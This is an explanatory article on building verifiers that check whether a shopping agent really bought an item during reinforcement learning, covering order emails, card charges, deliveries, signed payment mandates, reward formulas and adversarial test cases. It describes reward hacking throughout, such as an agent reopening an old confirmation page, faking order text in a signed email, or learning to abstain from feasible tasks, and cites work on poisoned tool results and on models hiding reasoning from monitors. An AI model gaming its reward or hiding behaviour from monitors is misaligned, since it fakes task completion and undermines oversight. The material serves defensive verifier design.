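The verifier also has to establish that the shop sent the email, usually with DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server uses a private key to sign the body and selected header lines. The domain's owner publishes the matching public key in the domain's DNS records, and the receiving server uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's private key signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since.

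Anyone can validly sign mail for a domain they own, so the verifier must also check that the shop uses the signing domain. Some shops send mail through a mailing company whose domain appears in the signature, so the verifier needs a list of acceptable domains for each shop.

An email can have a genuine signature from the shop's domain and still contain text the agent wrote. If the shop lets customers email a product to a friend with a personal note, the agent can write "order received, one Hallam K2, $38" in the note, and the shop's server will sign the email. A verifier should therefore read the order number and total only from their fixed places in the shop's order template.

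Even when developers can read the shop's mail log, it is not a reliable substitute for an inbox, because "delivered" in such a log commonly means only that the recipient's mail server accepted the message. That server may later file it as spam, quarantine it or discard it. An email in the spam folder is as good evidence that the agent bought a kettle as one in the inbox, so the verifier should search both.

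Most order emails arrive within a few minutes. Some mail servers reject the first delivery attempt from an unfamiliar sender and accept a later one, which can delay the email by minutes or hours. A missing email is therefore weak evidence that the agent failed, especially soon after the order.

### Card charges

A program can read pending and posted charges through the bank's data interface or through notifications from the card issuer. As with email, it helps to give each episode its own identifier, in this case a virtual card number that works for only one task, so that every entry on the card belongs to that episode. On a shared card, the verifier has to distinguish the agent's purchase from anything the user bought at the same shop that day.

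The verifier matches the merchant, the amount and the date. A statement may show the name of a parent company or payment firm instead of the merchant's, so a developer should make one purchase and note how it appears. The verifier should use the transaction date, since the posting date depends on how quickly the shop and the banks process the charge.

The amount needs the most care. A shop can claim less than it put on hold but not more, according to the payments company Airwallex, so a pending $38 may post as $34 if the shop waives the delivery fee. If the user had also ordered a $20 teapot that shipped separately, the account might show $38 on Tuesday and $20 on Friday. The verifier should therefore compare totals:

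posted charges − refunds = order total.

A check that looks for a single $58 charge would wrongly reject this purchase, and so would a check that adds up the charges on Wednesday.

Charges sometimes take longer than the usual two to five days to post. Capital One's *What to know about pending transactions* gives a limit of 14 days in some cases. NerdWallet's *How Long Do Pending Transactions on a Credit Card Take?* lists up to eight days for American Express, three to five business days for Bank of America, and three days from the merchant's approval for Chase. If a shop charges only on dispatch, the time it takes to pack the order is added to these figures.

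A pending charge can also disappear while the order is still open. Stripe notes that in 2024 Visa shortened holds from seven days to five for online payments that the merchant initiates, such as a later charge to a saved card. If a shop is slow to pack an order, the hold may expire and the shop may have to request the money again. An agent's order can also be charged at a different time from a person's. WooCommerce warns that in some configurations the shop captures payment for "agentic orders" automatically, even if the owner has chosen to capture it later.

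Pending entries produce false passes too. Some shops place a small temporary hold to test a new card, so an agent that saves the card to the account and then stops may leave an entry that has the right merchant and date and differs from a real purchase only in its amount.

A posted charge is much better evidence than a confirmation email that money moved, but it normally doesn't list the goods. A $34 toaster with $4 delivery produces the same charge as any other $38 order. An agent rewarded only for a $38 charge could learn to buy whatever had the shortest checkout, perhaps a digital gift card, since that needs no delivery address.

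A charge can still be refunded or disputed after it posts. A refund appears later as a separate credit. Disputes mostly begin after posting because, as Chase explains, most issuers can't dispute a charge while its amount may still change. Cardholders often have about four months to raise a dispute. A developer therefore has to pick a date after which the verdict on a purchase is final, and accept that a few purchases will be undone after that date.

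### Deliveries

Delivery is the strongest of the three signals and also the slowest. A carrier's scan at the buyer's door rules out most of the ways an order can fail, because it shows that the shop had the item, did not cancel the order and shipped something.

A verifier can take the tracking number from the shop's dispatch email and look up the parcel's history with the carrier. To confirm that the parcel belongs to the order, it checks that the shop attached the number to that order, that the carrier first handled the parcel after the order date, and that the destination is right, though carriers often disclose only the town and postcode. A status such as "label created" means that someone has printed a label, but the carrier may not have the parcel yet.

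The carrier's record doesn't show what is in the box. If the agent wrongly ordered the copper kettle, the carrier will still deliver it to 14 Mill Lane on time and the check will pass. An agent that did everything right will also fail the check if a thief steals the parcel from the lorry.

Reuters (2026) tested Muse, Meta's personal agent, and tracked its purchases through delivery. Between November 9 and 20, reporters had Muse buy gifts for five fictional relatives, with a budget of $200 and a delivery deadline of November 23. Muse asked for approval before completing each purchase. It bought five items, including a pillow from Lowe's for $32.64, Nike shoes from Dick's Sporting Goods for $68 and headphones from Best Buy for $33.73.

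Two of the five items arrived by the deadline, two came a day later, and one had still not arrived when Reuters published its account on November 30. The five purchases score 100% if the reward is for buying, 80% if it is for delivery by November 30, and 40% if it is for delivery on time. Five parcels are too few to estimate a delivery rate, but they show how much the score depends on the signal chosen. Reuters doesn't say who was to blame for the late parcels. The carrier isn't always solely responsible, because a user who sets a deadline wants the agent to choose a shop that can meet it.

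Muse also got stuck 11 times when finalising purchases. It tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, failed each time, and completed a purchase from Sephora instead. Switching shops was sensible, but a verifier should check for stray charges in cases like this. If one of the Ulta attempts had gone through without a confirmation page, the user would have paid for two sets.

The table covers the main signals for an ordinary online order. The email and delivery timings are rough.

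| Signal | Typical delay after the order | Main false pass | Main false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order email in the mailbox | Minutes, occasionally hours | The shop acknowledges an order and then can't collect the payment | The mail is late, or a filter discards it |
| Pending charge | Seconds to minutes | A hold that tests a new card, or one that the shop later releases | The shop requests the money only on dispatch |
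| Posted charge | Two to five business days, sometimes 14 to 30 days | Different goods at the same price, or a later refund | Several part-charges, or an unfamiliar merchant name |
| Dispatch notice | Hours to days | A printed label with no parcel behind it | The item is on back order |
| Delivery scan | Days to weeks | The wrong goods in the box | Loss, theft or delay on the way |

### What a posted charge leaves open

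An agent can pay the right shop the right amount for something the buyer didn't want. Visa's Agentic Commerce Benchmark, published on November 5, 2026, measures how often agents choose badly. Visa tested 22 models from 12 labs on 15 shopping scenarios, with three attempts at each. The customer mentions only some requirements, and the agent has to ask about the rest. A run passes only if the agent uncovers every requirement and makes the right decision, which may be to buy nothing.

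In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), another agent played the customer. In the television scenarios, the customer's list included compatibility with a child's games console, a 30-day return window and Dolby Vision. The most successful agents were versions of Gemini and Muse, which succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 76% for a Claude agent and 64% for the best OpenAI agent.

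Overall, 57.2% of runs passed, and 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, still ended in a purchase. Visa therefore counted at least 29% of the purchases as failures. The true share is higher because some of the passes were correct decisions not to buy. In a few of the failed runs, the agent may have bought a suitable television without asking enough questions, which also counts as a failure.

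Visa has not yet extended the test to checkout, payment or order placement, so no money was spent. In a live shop, each of those unsuitable purchases could have produced a real order, a genuine email and a posted charge. This is much less of a problem for the kettle task, where the user names the model, than it would be for a request like "Buy me a good kettle."

The charge may also stand even if the user objects. TechSpot reports that Target changed its terms so that anything the Gemini agent buys for a customer who has authorised it, even the wrong item, counts as a transaction "authorized by you". So the lack of a refund is poor evidence that the user was satisfied.

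### Signed payment records

Payment companies are trying to close this gap by attaching a signed record of the buyer's approval to each purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one such scheme. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

For the kettle, the version set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would work roughly as follows when the user is present:

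1. The shop sends the agent a checkout listing one K2 at a total of $38, signed with the shop's own key.
2. The agent prepares two documents. The Checkout Mandate authorises this purchase, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment for it. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the checkout.
3. The user reads the details on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and approves them. This produces the signed mandates.
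4. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and the hash, and return receipts that record acceptance or an error.

Because both mandates contain the same hash, nobody can attach the approval for a $38 kettle to another basket. A verifier that holds the mandates and receipts can match a payment to an order exactly, instead of guessing from merchant names and dates. The payment receipt also comes long before a charge posts, but it shows only that the payment side accepted the mandate, not that the kettle reached Dayton.

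AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. The user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the final mandates with its own key. In training, the agent's signature should not count as evidence, because the agent can sign anything. The useful evidence is the receipts from the shop and the payment processor. The agent may not present a second set of pre-signed limits until it has a receipt rejecting the first, a rule that would help with the kettle that an agent orders twice.

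On its website, the project promises AP2 users "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". Critics think this claims too much. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks that cover all eight. Their analysis assumes that nobody can forge a signature. Even so, a false catalogue entry or a poisoned tool result can lead the agent to prepare the wrong purchase before anything is signed, and every signature on it will then be valid.

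A wrong purchase can pass the checks even without an attacker. Suppose the agent turns "one Hallam K2 for under $40" into "one kettle for under $40", and the user approves the limits without noticing the change. If the copper kettle is on sale at $35, the agent can buy it and every check will pass. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), a consumer who gives an agent $3,000 for a holiday has approved a budget but not every choice within it.

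An essay by Aashis Luitel, which Stuff (2026) republished, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The shop has a record of the order, the payment service has a record of the charge and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge with the instruction. Luitel says the AP2 protocol provides part of that connection, because its records can show the limits the user approved, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep the evidence. Fortune published the same essay as *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), with a headline that calls the protocol "no help" with a purchase the user didn't approve, which goes further than Luitel does.

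American Express faces the same limit. In October 2026 it published a framework for recording a customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, before an agent buys. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the company also plans to protect cardholders against agents' errors, but that claims may fail if the request used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice". In the kettle task, a program could use a signed record to check the model, the price and the address, but not whether the kettle was "good" if the user never defined the word.

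### Privacy, cost and simulated accounts

A verifier that searches a real inbox for one order email has access to everything else in it, including medical letters and password resets. A card account reveals where its owner eats, travels and sees a doctor. People already disagree about how much user data shopping agents should hold. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, alleging that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. It also reports that Meta's launch announcement had described secure storage and an agent that could not see passwords or payment methods.

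Signed records can reduce the exposure a little. Verifiable Intent, a related standard from Mastercard and Google, lets each party share only the part of the record another party needs, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. A verifier could then confirm the kettle payment without reading the rest of the statement.

Real purchases are also expensive. At the start of the worked example, the agent buys the kettle in 29.4% of attempts, so in a round of 1,000 attempts it would buy 294 kettles for about $11,200. The developers would have to store the kettles or return them. Returning them would fill the card account with refunds, and several hundred identical orders would probably set off the shop's fraud screening.

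Developers can get most of the benefit from a test inbox and a simulated payment ledger. A test inbox is a mail server that accepts every message for a domain the developers own and forwards none of them. Each episode gets a new address. The verifier can read the messages through a simple interface, but the agent can't unless the task requires it.

A simulated ledger is a small program that stands in for the card issuer. It receives payment requests from the training shop, approves or refuses them, and keeps a list of pending entries, posted charges and refunds. Payment companies offer some of this ready-made. For example, sample code from Stripe runs in a test mode that accepts an invented card number with any future expiry date. A second number triggers the extra identity check that some banks require. The ledger's clock is also simulated, so five business days can pass in a fraction of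 a second.

The email and the charge are useful evidence only if displaying the thank-you page doesn't trigger them. If the training shop sends the email and records the charge whenever it displays that page, an agent that reopens an old page will generate a new email and a new charge, and all three signals will wrongly indicate a purchase. The saved order should trigger the email, and a payment request for that order should trigger the charge. The ledger should run as a separate program with its own password, so that a faulty shop page can't write to it.

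The simulation should also refuse some cards, delay some emails, split some charges and let some holds expire, as happens with real purchases. Otherwise the developers won't find out that their matching rules mark correct purchases as failures. They can set realistic rates and delays by buying a few kettles from real shops, with a dedicated mailbox and card, and noting when each email and charge arrives.

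## Combining the signals into one reward

Emails, charges, order records and screenshots can all be wrong or late, but training needs a single reward number for each episode, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining them. The rule can be imperfect as long as it gives a higher reward for completing a purchase than for reaching a confirmation page without one.

### How accurate the check must be

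Suppose an episode earns 1 if the confirmation page appears and a further check also passes, and 0 otherwise. Honest buying succeeds with probability *h*, and the shortcut brings up the page with probability *s*. The check misses a share *m* of real purchases and wrongly passes a share *f* of the shortcut's pages. An honest attempt then earns *h*(1 − *m*) on average and a shortcut attempt earns *sf*, so honest buying earns more if

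*f* < *h*(1 − *m*)/*s*.

In the earlier worked example, *h* was 0.30 and *s* was 0.90. If the check misses 10% of real purchases, the limit on *f* is 0.27/0.90, or 30%. This is a lenient standard, since a check that wrongly passed a quarter of all shortcuts would still push training towards buying, though slowly.

The limit falls as purchases get harder. If honest buying succeeds only 2% of the time, perhaps because the checkout has an awkward date picker, the limit is 2%. If the purchase is impossible, *h* is zero and any false pass favours the shortcut. With a false-pass rate of 5%, the agent would therefore learn, in the same training run, to make easy purchases honestly and to take the shortcut on the hardest ones.

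Developers can also meet the standard by raising *h*. *Echoverse*, a July 2026 Microsoft paper by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, describes imitation applications for training computer-use agents. In the imitation lodging site, a faulty guest-count control blocked bookings. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that could go through from 48% to 78%.

Before reinforcement learning, they also had the starting agent try each task four times, and kept only the tasks it solved once, twice or three times. This filter removes most of the purchases with a very small *h*. But it relies on the verifier to count the successes, so any impossible purchases it kept would be ones the verifier had wrongly passed at least once.

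### What studies of noisy verifiers found

The best-known theoretical result on this question is more optimistic than the threshold above. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with a verifier that makes random errors. They find that the outcome depends on

*J* = 1 − *m* − *f*,

which is the share of correct answers the verifier passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If *J* is above zero, the model learns the task, and errors only slow it down. If *J* is below zero, the model gets worse. Their experiments on programming tasks switched from learning to unlearning at about the predicted point.

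A positive *J* doesn't guarantee that the kettle agent earns more reward by buying honestly. With *m* at 10% and *f* at 35%, *J* is 0.55, well above zero, yet the shortcut earns 0.315 per attempt and honest buying earns 0.27. This happens because the theory compares correct answers with wrong ones, while the agent can choose only whether to try an honest purchase, not whether it succeeds. Most of its honest attempts fail and earn nothing. If honest buying and the shortcut both reached the page every time, honest buying would earn more exactly when *J* is positive.

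The theory also assumes that the agent can't influence the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested a case where it can. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a verifier that also passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word, and their accuracy stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", they wrote code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

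The kettle shortcut is closer to "python", because the agent takes it instead of buying the kettle. Egashira and colleagues also found that the initial false-pass rate was a poor predictor of the damage. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted a narrower range of wrong answers on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted a wider range on both sides.

Misses did much less harm in the same experiments. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. A shopping agent whose verifier couldn't read the emails from guest checkouts would probably learn to log in first, which is harmless. Misses do more harm when they cover a whole group of tasks, such as every order from one shop, because the agent then can't earn a reward on any of them.

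Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that the model can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. Not every leaky verifier does such damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that let some wrong code through. Nearly half of the leaked reward went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance, but false passes did not become more common during training. By contrast, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that training on a verifier that accepted too much lowered true performance in every replication run. Training on a second lenient verifier with a different structure gave even worse results.

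This research is mostly about mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents. The argument about the kettle agent therefore relies on the arithmetic and on a fairly close analogy to mathematics and code.

### Paying for an honest report of failure

Some requests can't succeed. The K2 may be sold out, or cost $46 everywhere. If the developer has set the stock to zero, any claim of a purchase is false, so the verifier can give it a reward of 0 without checking the email or the charge.

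That removes the shortcut's advantage, but the agent learns nothing when every attempt earns 0, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts. An honest report of failure needs its own reward. The agent could earn 1 if it orders nothing and tells the user that the K2 is sold out.

It is tempting to pay for such reports on every task, since honesty is always welcome. But an agent can make a failure report true by not trying. Suppose the report earns *r* everywhere, and that an agent that tries and fails goes on to report the failure in a share *a* of cases (in the rest it runs out of steps, say). Trying then earns *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*ar*, and giving up at once earns *r*. Giving up pays more if

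*r* > *h*(1 − *m*) / (1 − (1 − *h*)*a*).

If *a* is one half and *m* is 10%, this limit is about 0.42 for the ordinary kettle purchase and 0.035 for the purchase that succeeds 2% of the time. A report worth 0.5 would teach the agent to give up on both. Even an agent that reported all its failures would gain only 0.008 per attempt by trying the harder purchase first.

The reward should therefore depend on whether the purchase was possible, which the developer has to know independently of the agent's result. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) likewise treats feasibility as a property of the task and its environment, whereas success also depends on the agent, so an agent can go about a feasible task correctly and still fail. For an infeasible task, the paper requires the agent to identify the obstacle. If the K2 kettle is sold out, an agent that says "the shop is down" shouldn't get the full reward.

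Research on question answering shows that the size of the reward for abstaining strongly affects when a model answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats a fixed abstention reward as a parameter that controls how often the model abstains. In *TIAR* (2026), the usual scores of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, however hard the questions are.

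Even with the right incentive for each task, a model may learn to abstain from tasks it can do. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for wrong answers and 0 for abstaining. On 500 easy questions, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

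Answering the easy questions would have earned the model more reward than abstaining, but it stopped answering them because what it learned from the hard questions carried over. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. An agent trained on too many sold-out kettles might start to report that kettles in stock are unavailable. Developers can watch for this by tracking how often the agent gives up on purchases they know to be possible.

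Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and state its confidence in each answer. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, and the developer chooses how much confidence is enough only at deployment. In a training shop, the agent could always attempt the purchase and then state the probability that a correct order exists. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a related idea that OpenAI tried with a version of GPT-5. The model wrote a separate "confession" after its response, and a reward model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. A kettle agent trained this way would have a reason to admit that it had opened last week's page, provided that the admission didn't lower its reward for the purchase.

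### Requiring two signals

For purchases that are possible, the simplest way to reduce false passes is to require two signals. Suppose 20% of the shortcut's pages come with an email that satisfies the verifier and 5% with a charge that does. If the two errors are independent, both occur in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of cases. This is low enough even for the purchase that succeeds 2% of the time, because the shortcut would pass less often than a real attempt.

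But one fault may cause both errors. Suppose the page for last week's order has a "Pay again" button that charges the card $38 and sends a new email without creating a new order. Every false charge then comes with a false email, so the combined rate is 5%, the same as for the charge alone. That rate is still safe for the ordinary kettle purchase, but not for the 2% purchase.

The developer can't distinguish these cases by measuring the two rates separately, and has to count how often both signals are wrong in the same episode across a set of shortcut episodes. Such episodes may be rare at first and become more common, because shortcuts earn reward only when both signals are wrong.

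Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than adding the same number of independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. An email, a charge and a screenshot come from different systems, so they are probably more independent than nine opinions of one screenshot, unless the developers' own training shop generates all three.

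*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that reward hacking rose as more tasks shared the same verifier error, and that the effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model. A "Pay again" fault on every product page is therefore more dangerous than one that affects only kettles. Building the training shops on different software would make it harder for one trick to work in all of them.

Requiring both signals rejects more real purchases. If the email check misses 10% of them, the charge check misses 5%, and the misses are independent, then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% are rejected. Requiring both is usually still acceptable, because it lowers the limit on *f* for the ordinary purchase only from 30% to 28.5%.

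### Two out of three, and partial credit

A developer who doesn't want to reject one in seven real purchases might accept a purchase when any two of three signals pass. Whether this is safe depends on the third signal. The table compares the confirmation page and the order record as that third signal, assuming that each misses 2% of real purchases and that the record has a false-pass rate of 1%. The page has a false-pass rate of 100% because the shortcut, by definition, brings up the page. All these rates are invented.

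| Rule | False passes if errors are independent | Highest possible false-pass rate | Real purchases rejected if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and charge | 1% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Page, email and charge | 1% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Any two of page, email and charge | 24% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Order record, email and charge | 0.01% | 1% | 16.2% |
| Any two of order record, email and charge | 1.2% | 6% | 0.8% |

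If the page counts as one of the three signals, the shortcut already has one and needs only an email or a charge to pass a two-out-of-three rule. That rule lets through almost five times as many shortcuts as relying on the charge alone. With the order record in place of the page, it is much better and rejects hardly any real purchases. Requiring all three is still the only rule in the table that stays under the limit for the 2% purchase in the worst case.

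Another way to reduce misses is to add a fallback, a second check that the verifier runs only when the first one rejects an episode. According to Gupta and Joshi, one such system for mathematics improved the trained model by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and added 6% to the time per training step, but nobody reported how many wrong answers the second check let through. For the kettle, it seems safer to do the reverse and run the more demanding check only on episodes that pass the simpler one. At the start of the worked example, 31% of episodes reach the confirmation page, so the other 69% need no further checking.

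Partial credit is attractive because a reward of 0 for nearly every episode makes for slow learning. But suppose that the page earns 0.3, the email 0.3 and the charge 0.4. With the rates above, and ignoring the page's own misses, an honest attempt earns

0.30 × (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.285,

and a shortcut attempt earns

0.90 × (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.342.

The shortcut again earns more reward, even though requiring both the email and the charge would have prevented this. If the page earns a share *w* of the reward and the rest requires both the email and the charge, *w* must be below about 29% to prevent the shortcut from paying off for the ordinary purchase, and below 1% for the 2% purchase.

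Experiments on rubrics, which give points for separate criteria, show a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak and a strong verifier against a panel of reference models. True performance peaked partway through training with the weak verifier but was still improving at the end with the strong one. Even the strong verifier kept giving new credit for some criteria that the whole panel rejected.

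### Echoverse's combined reward

Pandya and colleagues gave credit for individual steps while keeping the final result decisive. They started with a 9-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's successful episodes, then trained it on five mock applications, including an online bank.

For each episode, a language model set the outcome reward by comparing the changes in the application's database, or the agent's answer, with a reference. It did not receive the screenshots or the agent's account of what it had done. A second judge used screenshots to give each step a reward of 1 if the action had taken effect and the next step built on it. Repeated clicks, errors and aimless scrolling earned 0.

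Three rules limited what the agent could gain from the step judge. The last step earned nothing if the outcome was wrong, stopping with a wrong outcome incurred a penalty of 0.1, and the final evaluation excluded the step scores. If an agent asked to buy a kettle went straight to last week's order page, it would therefore get no credit for stopping there.

The score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0% after 50 training steps, a gain of eleven or twelve tasks. With so few tasks, each score has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The experiment shows that a reward of this kind can work, but the researchers didn't train a comparison agent without the step judge, so it's unclear how much the judge contributed.

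The database check also passes runs that make changes the task didn't ask for. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that stars an email as well as marking it read. A check for shopping tasks would need to be stricter.

### Evidence that arrives late

A combined reward can't use a charge that hasn't posted yet. The developer could delay the reward until the charge posts, but with a five-day wait between rounds, the ten rounds of the worked example would take 50 days. Training could continue during the wait, but each reward would then be for the behaviour of an older version of the agent. A training shop avoids the wait because its ledger is simulated.

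On a live shop, developers can leave undecided episodes out of training, as AliyunConsoleAgent's developers did when their two judges disagreed. This is better than guessing, but it has side effects. If one shop's emails are always slow, the agent never learns to buy there. Dropped episodes also don't get the low score that a failure would, so training discourages clear failures more than unclear ones. A rising share of undecided episodes is a reason to check what the agent is doing.

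### Checking a sample

Developers can also reward the agent as soon as it reaches the confirmation page and look for the order in only a sample of episodes. If they check 200 confirmation pages and find no order for 12 of them, then 94% of the pages matched a real order, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 97%.

This estimate applies only to the version of the agent that produced those pages. In the worked example, the figure falls from 94% to 60% within four rounds, so developers would need to repeat the audit every few rounds.

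Studying the reward curve cannot replace the audit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that if a verifier never rejects a correct response, even the complete training record, with every response and verdict, looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are false passes. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the verifier.

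The researchers also used audits to correct training. A small language model had to replace digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer with those two digits correct. After ordinary training, 99.4% of responses passed the verifier but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added a correction that makes wrong responses less likely when an audit finds that they passed, adjusted so that it doesn't slow the rise in passing responses. When they audited every passing response, 97.2% of responses were correct, and when they audited only a quarter, 95.2% were.

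These results are striking, but they come from a model with half a billion parameters and a task with a single, very regular loophole. A shop may have several loopholes, and auditing one reveals little about the others.

A cruder method is to reward every confirmation page, audit a random quarter of them, and replace the reward with a penalty *L* when an audit finds no order. A shortcut attempt then earns 0.90 × (0.75 − 0.25*L*). For the ordinary purchase, honest buying earns more once *L* exceeds about 1.7. When *L* is 3, the shortcut earns nothing on average, so it has no advantage over honest buying however hard the purchase is.

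Large penalties make mistakes in the audit more harmful. If the audit overlooks one real order in ten, a penalty of 3 lowers the average reward for a real purchase from 1 to 0.90. The penalty might also make the agent reluctant to buy at all, like the model that stopped answering easy questions.

Auditing occasional rounds in full may work less well than auditing some episodes in every round. When Egashira and colleagues used a fully reliable verifier in one step out of ten, it mostly rescued the models whose accuracy had stalled. The "python" models still collapsed, and preventing that required using the reliable verifier in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behavior that triggered the false passes and learned to combine it with correct answers. A kettle agent can't combine the two so easily, since opening last week's page doesn't help it buy a kettle.

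### Keeping one signal out of training

An agent can learn to satisfy any signal in its reward, so some developers leave one signal out and use it only to evaluate the finished agent.

The clearest argument for this comes from a debate about detecting misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train models to pass the test, the misaligned ones may learn to pass it, in which case a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If developers instead use the test only after training and discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

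The same reasoning applies to the kettle purchase. If training rewards the agent for the email but not for the charge, it gives the agent no particular incentive to produce false charges. If the share of its passes that have no charge rises from round to round, the agent has probably found a way to get the email without buying the kettle.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to *Validating against a misalignment detector*, accepts that training on a signal usually makes it a worse test but points out that it can also produce more good models. The odds that a model is good after passing are the odds before the test multiplied by the strength of the test. If training on the charge raised the share of honest agents from 10% to 60% but made the charge useless as a test, developers would still do better than the 50% in the example and would throw away fewer expensive training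 runs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also tentatively favours training on more such signals, but acknowledges that this partly trains models to hide bad behaviour.

Holding a signal back doesn't fully protect it. A developer who changes the training shop each time the agent fails the final test is slowly fitting the agent to that test. Training on related signals can have a similar effect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training models to produce safe-looking outputs could also make their written reasoning look safe, although the reward never used the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to avoid, where possible, training that reasoning to look good, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

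For a shopping agent, the accuracy threshold can help the developer decide which signals to put in the reward. On the ordinary kettle purchase, the email alone has a false-pass rate of 20%, below the limit of 30%, so the developer can train on the email and keep the charge as an independent check. On the 2% purchase, training on the email alone would teach the shortcut, so the charge has to go into the reward. The developer then needs something else for the independent check, such as the order record or a person reviewing a sample of orders.

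## Testing the verifier with cases built to fool it

A developer needs episodes whose correct verdict is known to measure how often a check wrongly passes a shortcut. Ordinary purchases are the easiest to collect, but they show only whether the check rejects good work, so a check that passed every episode would get a perfect score on them.

Developers do make this mistake. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that the data company Scale AI had coding models write 603 verifiers for office tasks. Every verifier gave full marks to the reference answer for its task. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for 38 of the tasks, an error that would make each document useless in practice. None of the 38 verifiers failed its damaged document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 marked the number wrong, but it was one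 item in a weighted average, so the total score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

Before using a new checking program, Scale AI now gives it a defective result and confirms that the score drops. Shi and colleagues also recommend making the most important facts pass-or-fail, so that correct answers on other items can't make up for an error in one of these. For the kettle, these facts would include the model, the quantity and the address.

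### Thirteen cases for the kettle task

A test case for the verifier is a saved episode containing the agent's actions, screenshots and final message, along with the shop's database, the mailbox and the payment ledger as they stood afterwards. A developer can produce one with a script instead of waiting for an agent to misbehave. Causing the failure in the training shop is safer than editing the database by hand, because an edited database may contain clues that a real failure wouldn't leave, such as a stock count that doesn't add up.

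| Case | Correct verdict | A check that would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the shop and stops | Fail | One that counts last week's order |
| The agent fills in everything correctly but stops at the review page | Fail | One that gives most of the credit for the form |
| The agent reopens last week's confirmation page | Fail | One that accepts any confirmation page |
| The card issuer refuses the payment after the page loads | Fail | One that relies on the page or the order email |
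| The agent buys the copper kettle, on sale at $34 | Fail | One that looks only for a $38 charge |
| The agent buys two kettles | Fail | One that requires at least one kettle |
| The agent buys the kettle, then requests a cancellation that takes effect five minutes later | Fail | One that reads the order once, straight away |
| The agent has the shop resend last week's order email | Fail | One that goes by the email's arrival time |
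| The K2 is sold out and the agent reports buying it | Fail | One that trusts the agent's message |
| The page never loads after a correct order | Pass | One that requires the page |
| The agent uses a one-click button, so no basket or checkout appears | Pass | A screenshot judge that expects a checkout |
| The agent puts the copper kettle in the basket, removes it and buys the standard one | Pass | One that rejects any episode involving the copper kettle |
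| The shop saves the new address to the customer's address book | Pass | A database check that allows no other changes |

The four successes test whether the check has become too strict. If the list held only failures, a check that rejected everything would get them all right, and each repair would tend to make the verifier reject more.

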